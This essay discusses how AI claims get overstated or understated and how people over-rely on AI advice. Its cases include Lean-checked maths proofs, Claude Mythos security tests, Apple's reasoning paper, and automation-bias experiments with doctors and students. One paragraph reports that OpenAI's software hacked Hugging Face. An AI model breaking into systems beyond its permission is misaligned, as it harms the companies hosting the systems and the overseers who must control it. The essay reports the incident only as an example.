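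Around 45% of OpenAI's papers came with code for Lean, a program that checks a proof by reducing it to tiny logical steps. None of the three withdrawn papers did. When Lean accepts a proof, the theorem in the code is true, but a reader still has to check that it is the theorem in the paper. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard illustrates the problem with Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no three positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Someone who writes this in Lean with its standard natural numbers, forgetting that they include zero, has written a false statement, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will still accept the statement as meaningful, although it should reject any attempted proof.

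Buzzard counted about 38 OpenAI theorems, out of 290 with Lean code, where the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960. Its code proves a corollary that Buzzard considers impressive in itself, but not the main theorem. OpenAI had supplied the code with the papers and never claimed that it always covered the main theorem. A journalist who wrote that a computer had checked 45% of the results would therefore have exaggerated, and the error would not have come from the company. Buzzard added that in many cases nobody had yet done the checks he recommends, and that he had no reason to expect failures.

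The best-known result in the release is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns networks of points that each need a colour, with a rule on every link such that the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. If all the rules can hold at once, the colours are easy to find, because choosing one point's colour determines the rest. The conjecture is that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell a network where 99% of the rules can hold at once from one where at most 1% can. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. It follows that for many practical optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard too.

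OpenAI's model proved the conjecture, and the release included a Lean version of the proof. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Her judgment bears directly on Gebru and Bender's complaint about novelty, and she is the kind of expert they had asked people to listen to.

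Mathematicians now argue more about what to do with such results than about whether they are real. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems" but warn that a rush to translate all of mathematics into code could do lasting damage. In May, Meta had released what it called a formal version of 26 textbooks, which turned out to be full of errors. In a similar-sounding announcement in September, Anthropic said that its agents had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to check it, and he told Anthropic that he could not vouch for the work until he had seen the code run. The company lent him a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code passed.

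OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians before the October release and promised better citations and clearer writing in future papers (OpenAI, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) quotes mathematicians advising the company who called it "the beginning, not the completion". *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future* (Chu, 2026) reports that in November Bryna Kra of Northwestern University, on a panel with Buckmaster, told an MIT audience that mathematics had changed more in two months than in the previous hundred years.

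### Claude Mythos

Security claims are harder to check from outside, because a company has good reasons to keep the details of unfixed flaws secret. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which it described as better than most security experts at finding software weaknesses. It gave access to selected organisations and held back a general release. Critics suspected that restricting the release was also good marketing.

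One figure from the announcement was repeated especially widely. When Anthropic asked its models to turn known flaws in the web browser Firefox into working attacks, Mythos succeeded in 72% of attempts and its predecessor in about 1%. Critics who read the technical documentation noticed that the test environment imitated the browser without some of its normal defences, and that nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws, which Firefox's developers had already fixed. When Anthropic removed those two flaws from the test, the rate of full success fell to 4.4%.

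Anthropic reported both figures, so it had not hidden the weaker one. But people who repeated "72%" usually left out the conditions, and many readers must have pictured a model that breaks into real browsers three times out of four, which the test did not measure. The test showed a large improvement over the earlier model on the same task. The missing defences do not explain that improvement, because they were missing for the earlier model too.

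The AI Security Institute, a British government body, ran its own tests that month. One was a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. The simulated network had no staff defending it, so the institute could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected company. The Firefox test had the same kind of limitation, but this time the testers had no product to sell, and they found a real advance.

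AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, raised a different challenge. It gave small, cheap models the pieces of code in which Mythos had found its most publicised flaws, and many of them spotted the same flaws. That weakens the idea that only Mythos could recognise such errors. However, AISLE had already picked out the right pieces of code. A model that searches a whole program has to find them itself, which may take most of the effort.

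By November, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed on Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). The low number of fixes is a fair objection to any claim that the project has already made software much safer. It is weaker evidence about the model's ability, since volunteers may not have got through the reports, and some reports may be mistaken.

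Gebru and Bender's other main example was a series of incidents that began when OpenAI's software hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They cited security experts who blamed OpenAI's neglect of basic precautions rather than a machine acting on its own. The experts may well be right, but poor precautions explain why the system had the opportunity to break in, and it still needed the skill to do so.

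### The opposite error

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), Samuel Bowman, then at New York University and later at Anthropic, argued that researchers tired of hype had started to describe failures more broadly than their evidence allowed. One of his examples involved a sound experiment from 2017, in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a misleading sentence to the paragraphs in the SQuAD reading test, and the average score of 16 systems fell from 75% to 36%. Newer systems soon handled such sentences much better, but researchers kept citing the experiment as if it described language technology in general.

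He also criticised conclusions drawn from tests that researchers had built to be hard for one model. If researchers keep only the questions that a model gets wrong, that model will score zero on the test, however good it is. The low score shows that difficult questions exist, but it is very little evidence of how often the model fails in ordinary use.

Bowman argued that underclaiming damages researchers' credibility when the public can see a system doing what researchers said it could not. Underclaiming also makes it harder to warn people about harm. Someone who believes that a program cannot write a convincing paragraph will not worry about its use in fraud, and a government that expects no progress has no reason to prepare for any. His paper is an argument with examples and does not measure how common underclaiming is, or whether it has ever left a government unprepared. But the paper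 appeared before ChatGPT, and later events have tended to support its argument.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published the most famous recent dismissal, *The Illusion of Thinking*. It tested "reasoning" models and ordinary language models on puzzles of adjustable difficulty. The ordinary models did as well or better on easy puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Both kinds failed completely once the puzzles passed a certain size. Close to that point, the reasoning models began to write fewer intermediate steps, although they had room for more. Many commentators took the paper as proof that such models do not reason at all.

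One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 disks need 255 moves and 15 disks need 32,767. The models had to list every move, and one mistake made the whole answer wrong. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve 8 disks in 77% of attempts (0.999²⁵⁵), 10 disks in 36% and 15 disks practically never. The graph would show a collapse even though the model's accuracy on each move had not changed.

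Alex Lawsen, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, raised further objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that listed the AI model Claude Opus as its first author. He pointed out that the models could write only a limited amount of text. At about ten tokens (the word fragments in which models write) per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows 6,400 moves, enough for 12 disks but not 13. When he asked models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, they did well.

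His most damaging point concerned a river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Apple's researchers had included such cases and marked the models as failing them.

Lawsen later explained that he had written the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mathematical errors. People who disliked Apple's conclusion had shared the reply widely, apparently without checking it much.

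A Spanish team then repeated two of the experiments, in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025). When the team restricted the river puzzle to cases with a solution, the models handled more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models stumbled at around eight disks even when they could work through the puzzle in stages, so the limit on text did not fully explain the failures. Apple's researchers had found a real weakness in the models of early 2025, but the apparent weakness on the river puzzle came from their own test.

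Neither supports the broad reading of the title. Losing track of a 255-move puzzle without pen and paper would not show that people cannot think, and within 16 months language models were proving conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Those models may still make mistakes in very long lists of moves, so anyone who needs such a list would do better to ask for a program that generates it.

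### What the cases have in common

In several of these cases the measurement was correct but people described it wrongly. GPT-4 did score about 297, Mythos did succeed in 72% of the Firefox attempts, and the Apple team's models did fail at large towers. People went wrong by not mentioning the comparison group, the missing defences or the rule that a single slip counts as total failure. The emergency-room study of o1 was a similar case. With the Erdős claim of 2025 and the forecasting claim of 2024, the flaw was instead that the answers already existed, in old papers or in the data available to the model.

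Outsiders could correct these claims because they had something to check them against, such as an old percentile chart, published code or Bloom's knowledge of his own website. They also tended to be specialists in the subject rather than in AI. A correction could go out of date as fast as a claim, since it applied to one model at one time.

We can't tell from these examples how often bold claims about AI are wrong, because famous cases are not a fair sample. Suppose companies and researchers make 1,000 bold claims and 50 of them are false. If 40% of the false claims become famous, because public embarrassments make good stories, and only 2% of the true ones do, then 20 false claims and 19 true ones will be famous. Someone who knows only the famous cases would estimate that about half of bold claims are false, when only 5% are. For the same reason, famous dismissals don't show how often dismissals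 are wrong.

An unbiased estimate of the error rate requires a complete list of claims and a random sample from it. OpenAI's October release provides such a list for one model's mathematics. Specialists could draw 50 of the 722 manuscripts at random and check every step to estimate the error rate within a known margin, though the result would apply only to that model's mathematics.

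## Do people check an AI less when they believe it is capable?

The specialists who corrected these claims were looking for mistakes. Most people use an AI for tasks such as finishing a letter or planning a trip, and they will find a mistake only if something prompts them to look. Hype could do harm by making them look less often.

The answer depends on whether a flattering description raises people's expectations of a system, whether people with higher expectations use it differently, and whether seeing an AI's answer reduces checking regardless of expectations. Researchers have studied the effects of AI advice far more thoroughly than the effects of descriptions.

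Studies have mostly measured whether people rely on an AI's answers, rather than whether they check them. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish scepticism (suspecting that an answer may be wrong), verification (comparing it with another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). A nurse who doubts a chatbot's dose may still use it because the pharmacy is closed, and one who looks the dose up may misread the table. All 18 studies in the main table of their review examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. So when an experiment shows that people accepted a wrong answer, we often can't tell whether they tried to check it and failed or never tried.

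### Experiments with a sham AI

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) tested whether AI can have a placebo effect by telling people that an AI was helping them when there was no AI. Participants unscrambled letters to form English words. In the first experiment, the researchers told one group that it would get no help, a second that the program would pick easier puzzles after mistakes and harder ones after correct answers, and a third that an AI would adjust the difficulty by reading their heart rate and facial expressions through a webcam. All three groups actually got the same 20 puzzles in random order.

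People who thought the program was responding to their mistakes expected to do better than the group without help, and afterwards still thought they had. The more impressive-sounding webcam description did not significantly raise expectations. Neither description affected results. The group without help solved 71% of the puzzles, as did the group who thought the program was responding to their mistakes, and the webcam group solved 68%, a difference small enough to be chance.

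In the second experiment, each participant solved 40 puzzles with the sham webcam AI and 40 without it. This time the webcam story raised expectations. People predicted they would solve about 24 puzzles with the AI and 21 without. They solved about 24 either way, so their prediction was accurate for the AI round and too low for the other. Participants who expected the biggest benefit from the AI tended to improve most with it, but this correlation does not show that the expectation caused the improvement.

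One result comes close to measuring whether people checked the system. Participants in the mistake-based group could test what they had been told, because the next puzzle should have been easier after a wrong answer. They did not notice that it was false, and rated the puzzles as adapting to their performance much more than the group without help did (23.5 against 17.4 on a scale from 5 to 35). Kosch and colleagues conclude that people did not validate the system. But the falsehood may have been hard to detect. People probably fail most often on long words, and a word drawn at random after a long one is usually shorter, so a random order looks rather like one that gets easier after a mistake.

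*AI enhances our performance* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) found that people expected to do better with an AI whether they had read that it improved performance or made it worse. In the study, 64 people had to identify letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. Half of them read that the AI had improved earlier users' performance. The other half read that it had made performance worse and increased stress, and that it was "unreliable" and "risky". Averaged over estimates before and after the task, people thought they would get 142 of 200 letters right with the AI and 130 without it.

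They also responded faster when told on screen that the AI was active (604 milliseconds against 611) and were more accurate (90.1% against 89.4%). These differences are tiny, and only 27 of the 64 participants fully believed that an AI had been active.

With about 32 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the descriptions. A warning can apparently lower expectations if people take it in. In a follow-up with 90 people, everyone read the negative description, but half had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue. On a scale where 50 means no change in speed, that half put their expected speed with the AI at 61, against 70 in the other group. They also no longer predicted significantly more correct answers with the AI than without it.

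*Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) reports that 238 people found fictitious AI predictions about their own behaviour highly believable, although nobody had shown them that the system worked. People who believed the AI's predictions also tended to believe predictions based on astrology. If users already expect a lot from anything labelled AI, a seller's praise may add little to their expectations, and toning down advertisements may not help much.

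### Changing the words

In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Markus Langer and colleagues (2022) described automated decision systems to people under different names. In two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, the name had some effect on how complex a system seemed and how much people trusted it.

The evidence that human-like wording increases trust is weaker. Nanna Inie and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious products in either human-like or plain technical language. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products with the human-like descriptions, and the kind of product seemed to matter more than the wording alone. One of the researchers, Bender, wants to discard the term "artificial intelligence", so the team is unlikely to have been hoping for this result.

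A longer message had clearer effects. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed American adults without specialist knowledge a video of up to five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. A fourth group saw no video. The 470 participants then rated how far language models have 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. Those who saw the companion video attributed more of these capacities to the models than the other groups did. The machine and tool videos affected trust and general feelings about the models, but not beliefs about their mental capacities.

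Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment nine months later with 604 people and added a task in which participants used a model's answers to look up facts. People who had seen the machine video were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. Noticing a contradiction is a simple form of checking, so this is some of the best evidence that a description can change how people examine an AI's output. But the video also explained how a language model produces text, which is more than describing the model in different words. And believing that a model has intentions or gets tired is different from believing that it is accurate.

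Few experiments vary how an AI is described, for example as "superhuman", and then measure how much people check it. In *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) varied what players of the strategy game StarCraft II knew about an AI with superhuman abilities. Most of the players were simulated personas, whose reactions depend on what the simulation assumes about people, but 32 were real. They report that some novices became resentful or relied too much on the AI after learning about its abilities. Experienced players decided that it was unbeatable and settled for smaller goals, such as surviving longer. These players deferred to a claim about the AI, possibly to their disadvantage, since amateurs can beat superhuman Go programs once they learn the right strategy. However, the players had no advice to check, because the AI was their opponent.

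Another recent experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), has people read articles about AI with or without human-like wording and surveys their views before and after. It doesn't measure behaviour either. To fill the gap, researchers could give two groups the same program, describe it as "superhuman" to only one of them, and count how often people in each group open the source behind an answer.

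### Trick questions with a chatbot

Researchers know much more about what happens when people can ask an AI for the answer. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments in which 1,372 participants answered seven questions designed to suggest a wrong answer. In the most famous question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

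In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation each time. About half of its answers were wrong.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
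| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Accuracy rose by 25 points when the chatbot was right and fell by about 15 when it was wrong. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", by which they mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

The 80% figure overstates how much damage the advice did. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one the question already suggested, and people without a chatbot got more than half of the questions wrong. For every 100 questions on which the chatbot was wrong, people consulted and followed it on about 42, but they made only about 14 more mistakes than people without it. In around two-thirds of the cases where people followed the bad advice, they would probably have been wrong anyway. Some may have thought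 the answer over and found it convincing, in which case they erred through poor reasoning rather than lack of effort.

Averaged over good and bad advice, people with this very unreliable chatbot were somewhat more accurate than people without it (51% against 46%). Their confidence rose more, from 65% to 77%, and was not significantly lower among those who happened to get wrong advice more often.

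Shaw and Nave measured participants' trust in AI, which is close to a belief that it is capable. Participants who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often and were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. The odds of following a wrong answer were about three and a half times as high for people one standard deviation higher in trust (roughly the distance from an average participant to one in the top sixth). But the study did not vary trust and only asked about it after the task, so some people may have reported high trust because they had just relied on the chatbot. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong answers.

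The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. Without the chatbot, time pressure cut accuracy from 47% to 33%. Among regular users of the chatbot, those under time pressure scored 71% when it was right and 12% when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% for those without a time limit. Correct advice partly made up for the lack of time and wrong advice lowered accuracy further, but Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that time pressure made people less able to tell good advice from bad.

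In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without rewards or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers (92% against 88%), so they had become more selective, not just more suspicious. Because the rewards and feedback came together, we can't separate their effects. These participants also did much better on a question without the chatbot (64% against 42%), which suggests they were thinking harder in general.

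### Giving up on "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave's participants had to give an answer, but outside a laboratory people can also say that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on whether AI makes people less willing to admit this. In them, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always make up a wrong answer.

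In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult the model declined 6%. In a repeat with prerecorded wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. It made little difference whether people had asked for the advice. When the answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines, people declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without AI.

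Among participants with nothing at stake, those with AI got 9% of the questions right and those without it got 28%. The people with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers they would have given on their own. In the experiment that measured confidence, participants' confidence averaged 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it.

Paying people for correct answers helped a little. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. With these payments, participants who had access to AI asked for advice less often and got more answers right, for instance 16% instead of 11% in one experiment. In the same experiment, the share of questions they declined rose from 2% to 8%, still far below the 41% among paid participants without AI. Under this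 payment scheme, it makes sense to answer only if you are more than 50% sure. People with AI reported a confidence of about 74, so answering was reasonable given how sure they felt, but their confidence was much too high.

The participants had little reason to suspect that the researchers had chosen the questions to make the model fail. Whether it was reasonable for them to trust it is a separate question. They usually could not see the film, so following the advice was deference but not clearly automation bias. A trick question, by contrast, contains everything needed to find the chatbot's mistake.

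Both studies are limited because the researchers set how often the AI was wrong. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time and Marcoccia's almost always, far more often than a good current model is on ordinary questions. Marcoccia and colleagues found that some stronger models often answered their questions correctly, except for the hardest one, about a vehicle. The experiments can therefore show how people respond to a wrong answer, but not how often AI misleads people in daily life. If a system makes 2 mistakes in 100 answers and people accept 80% of its mistakes, they accept an average of 1.6 wrong answers per 100. But people might accept a larger share of the mistakes if a system is nearly always right, because they would have less reason to check.

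### When the AI has a good record

People also learn about a system's ability by using it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 questions on science, logic and probability and then discuss five of them with a chatbot, which tried to persuade them of a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the first of their four experiments, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the last conversation, the chatbot always disagreed with the student on a question the student was unsure about.

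The chatbot that had always been right persuaded the student in 95% of these last conversations, the one that had been right half the time in 80%, and the one that had always been wrong in 61%. This is evidence that people accept more from a system they have seen do well, and it is better evidence than a correlation with trust because Jones and colleagues assigned the chatbot's record at random. The chatbot with the perfect record was just as persuasive when its last answer was false as when it was true.

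The effect disappeared when students did not learn the correct answers. Without that feedback, according to Jones and colleagues' summary figures, they followed the consistently wrong chatbot 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38% of the time. With feedback, they followed the wrong one 21% of the time and the right one 67% of the time. Reliance tended to be high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. This fits the placebo experiments, in which people expected a lot before they had any reason to.

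Jones and colleagues point out that quick, clear feedback is rare in daily life. Someone who follows an AI's career advice may never learn whether it was good. But when people do see errors, they can overreact. In a 2015 study of "algorithm aversion", Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often avoided it afterwards, even though it forecast better than a person.

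These students could question the chatbot and think about its arguments, but the researchers excluded anyone who admitted to using outside sources. So the experiment shows how a good record affects persuasion, but it can't show whether a good record stops people from looking things up. Unlike an ordinary assistant, the chatbot also had instructions to be as persuasive as possible and permission to make things up.

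### Doctors and wrong suggestions

Professionals have training that students lack and can often see the evidence for themselves. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

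| Radiologists | Correct grades when the AI was right | Correct grades when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestions were correct. When they were wrong, the most experienced radiologists did about twice as well as the others but still chose the wrong grade more than half the time. This is automation bias in the strict sense, because the evidence against the suggestion was in the image. The study compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it does not show how many of the 12 mammograms the same radiologists would have graded correctly without AI.

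Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) included that comparison in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients who had trouble breathing. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate. Suggestions from a reasonably good AI model raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and suggestions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by about 11. That drop was much smaller than the mammography results might suggest, though the task and the measure were different.

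*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI. Each physician received a language model's recommendations for six written cases. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three cases. Those physicians scored 73%, compared with 85% for the others. If the whole difference came from those three cases, the errors lowered scores on them by an average of more than 20 percentage points, despite the training. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial does not show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

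Doctors can also reject good advice, as those who consulted GPT-4 on Brodeur's diagnostic puzzles often seem to have done. Any measure meant to make doctors more suspicious of AI could worsen this problem.

Regular use of AI may also weaken the skills people need to check it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at Polish centres before and after those centres introduced an AI tool for finding polyps. The share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28% to 22%. Patients in the two periods may have differed, so the tool may not explain the whole decline.

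### Which remedies make people more selective

A remedy can reduce overreliance on AI and still leave people worse off. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 answers right, and a user who overrides it finds the right answer half the time.

| The user's behaviour | Wrong AI answers accepted | Final answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 20 | 80 |
| After a general warning, overrides every fifth answer | 16 | 74 |
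| After a hint about typical errors, overrides 10 wrong and 4 right answers | 10 | 83 |

The general warning would seem to have worked if a researcher counted only the wrong answers people accepted. Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson found a similar problem in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, which gave 400 people a language model's advice on logic problems and numerical estimates. The study tested three remedies: a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain passages, and advice that left people to work out the final answer themselves. These reduced overreliance but generally did not make people better at choosing when to rely on the model. Marcoccia's cash payments are hard to judge for the same reason. Her team's model was almost always wrong, so anything that made people ignore it would have improved their scores.

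Shaw and Nave's combination of rewards and feedback passes the stricter test because people rejected more wrong answers and accepted more right ones. A company could copy part of this by regularly mixing questions with known answers into employees' work and showing them how they did.

General warnings worked least well in the research that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed. In one study, the familiar notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. More specific information seems to work better. When researchers told people where a system tends to fail, people caught more of its errors and relied on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. If that result holds more widely, sellers would help users more by saying where a program goes wrong than by merely avoiding the word "superhuman".

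People also rely less on wrong answers when there are visible contradictions or links to sources. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources help because they make checking easier. Explanations, however, can make people more willing to accept an answer whether it is right or wrong. In Jabbour's trial, highlighting the parts of an X-ray that the biased model had used did not significantly reduce the harm from its suggestions.

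Some designs force people to think, for example by making them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that such designs reduce overreliance but that users like them less than easier ones. Islam and colleagues built a literature-review tool that stops at several points until the user approves its work. After trying it for about 15 minutes, 35% of 63 users, mostly researchers and students, still reported high trust in AI summaries that nobody had checked. The survey did not record whether any of them compared a summary with its source papers.

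## When is deferring to an AI the right choice?

Remedies that make people check an AI more carefully help only if those people correct more mistakes than they introduce. They may not if the AI is much more accurate than they are. The sharpest dispute about this is in medicine, over whether doctors should be able to overrule an AI.

### The case for leaving the doctor out

The strongest case for deference is *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 opinion piece in the medical journal JAMA by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that AI alone is likely to provide better care than physicians, whether or not the physicians use AI, at five mental tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic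 diseases. They don't claim this for surgery or childbirth. They expect AI to be ready to work alone in some clinical workflows by 2030.

They argue that AI already matches or beats physicians at these tasks, and that once it is consistently better, letting physicians overrule it makes care worse. Emanuel told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that if an AI is right 99.9% of the time, it leaves almost no mistakes to correct, so a doctor who changes its answer is probably introducing one.

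Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises evidence comparing AI with human care. In 159 simulated consultations, physician evaluators rated Google's chatbot AMIE favourably 97% of the time for drawing out a patient's complaints, compared with 50% for human doctors. OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system made the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, at lower cost. In a 2023 trial, real diabetes patients who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

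The claim that doctors worsen the results of an AI that outperforms them is based on a review of 106 experiments, discussed below, and on two reasons to expect this effect. The first is algorithm aversion, which is strongest among highly trained experts. The second is the loss of skill that may come with regular use of AI. There is a precedent in chess, where by 2017 programs playing alone had surpassed even the best teams of a human and a program.

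Two of the four would profit if regulators let AI practise alone. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, an online clinic that his son Neal runs. Neal Khosla has written that the company's mission was to prove AI could outperform humans at medicine's "core cognitive work". Google and Microsoft ran the tests of their own systems. These interests are a good reason to examine the evidence closely, but they do not refute it.

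### Simulated patients and real ones

*American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper* (Landymore, 2026) reports that John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association (AMA), objected that some of the studies were simulations and that others contradicted the conclusion. The AMA represents doctors, so it has an interest too. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, Whyte asks whether anyone would want a language model to treat their chest pain in an emergency room. His question is about what patients want, which is separate from who would diagnose the pain more accurately.

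His point about simulations is much stronger, and Emanuel and his co-authors list it among their own caveats. Microsoft's test also barred the physicians from consulting colleagues, textbooks or the internet, so it compared the AI with doctors who lacked their usual resources. Even in Brodeur's emergency-room study, which used real records, the AI did not treat anyone.

Robert Wachter, a physician who wrote a book on AI in medicine, agrees that AI will often outperform doctors when given a tidy set of facts. He doubted that patients could supply those facts, and cited an Oxford study in which AI did much worse at diagnosis when laypeople typed in the case. Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026). They pointed out that the participants were describing somebody else's illness, and that one reduced "the worst headache of their life" to a "bad headache".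 People with that headache would probably have described it better, though real patients also leave out details they don't know are important.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler also cited a study of 461 real visits. An AI questioned each patient online and recommended treatment, then a physician saw the patient and could look at the recommendation. The physicians' own recommendations were worse than the AI's. Real visits are better evidence than simulations, but the physicians may not have read the AI's advice, and better recommendations do not necessarily make patients healthier.

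Sumant Ranji, a hospital physician in San Francisco, bases his main objection on that last gap. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, he draws on decades of attempts to improve hospitals to argue that doing better on a measurable step often fails to produce better care. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI support improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect how often treatment failed. The trial tested clinicians with AI, so it does not show how AI would have done alone. Most research would miss this difference between documentation and results for patients, since *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task rather than patient outcomes.

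The claim that AI alone gives better care remains unproven for most of medicine. Researchers can more easily examine whether a doctor can worsen the results of a better-performing AI, because this depends on a few quantities they can measure.

### When review helps

Suppose an AI gives the wrong answer in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer notices a share *d* of those errors and finds the right answer for a share *c* of the errors they notice. The reviewer also overturns a share *f* of the AI's correct answers.

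Without review, accuracy is 1 − *e*. With review, the correct answers that survive make up (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) of all cases, and the repaired errors add *e* × *d* × *c*. Review therefore improves accuracy only if

*e* × *d* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

In words, the reviewer has to fix more wrong answers than they spoil right ones. Take a reviewer who notices half of the errors (*d* = 0.5), fixes 80% of those (*c* = 0.8) and overturns one correct answer in 20 (*f* = 0.05). In 1,000 cases, the results would be:

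| AI's error rate | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 40 | +4 points |
| 11.1% | 44 | 44 | None |
| 5% | 20 | 47.5 | −2.75 points |
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 50 | About −5 points |

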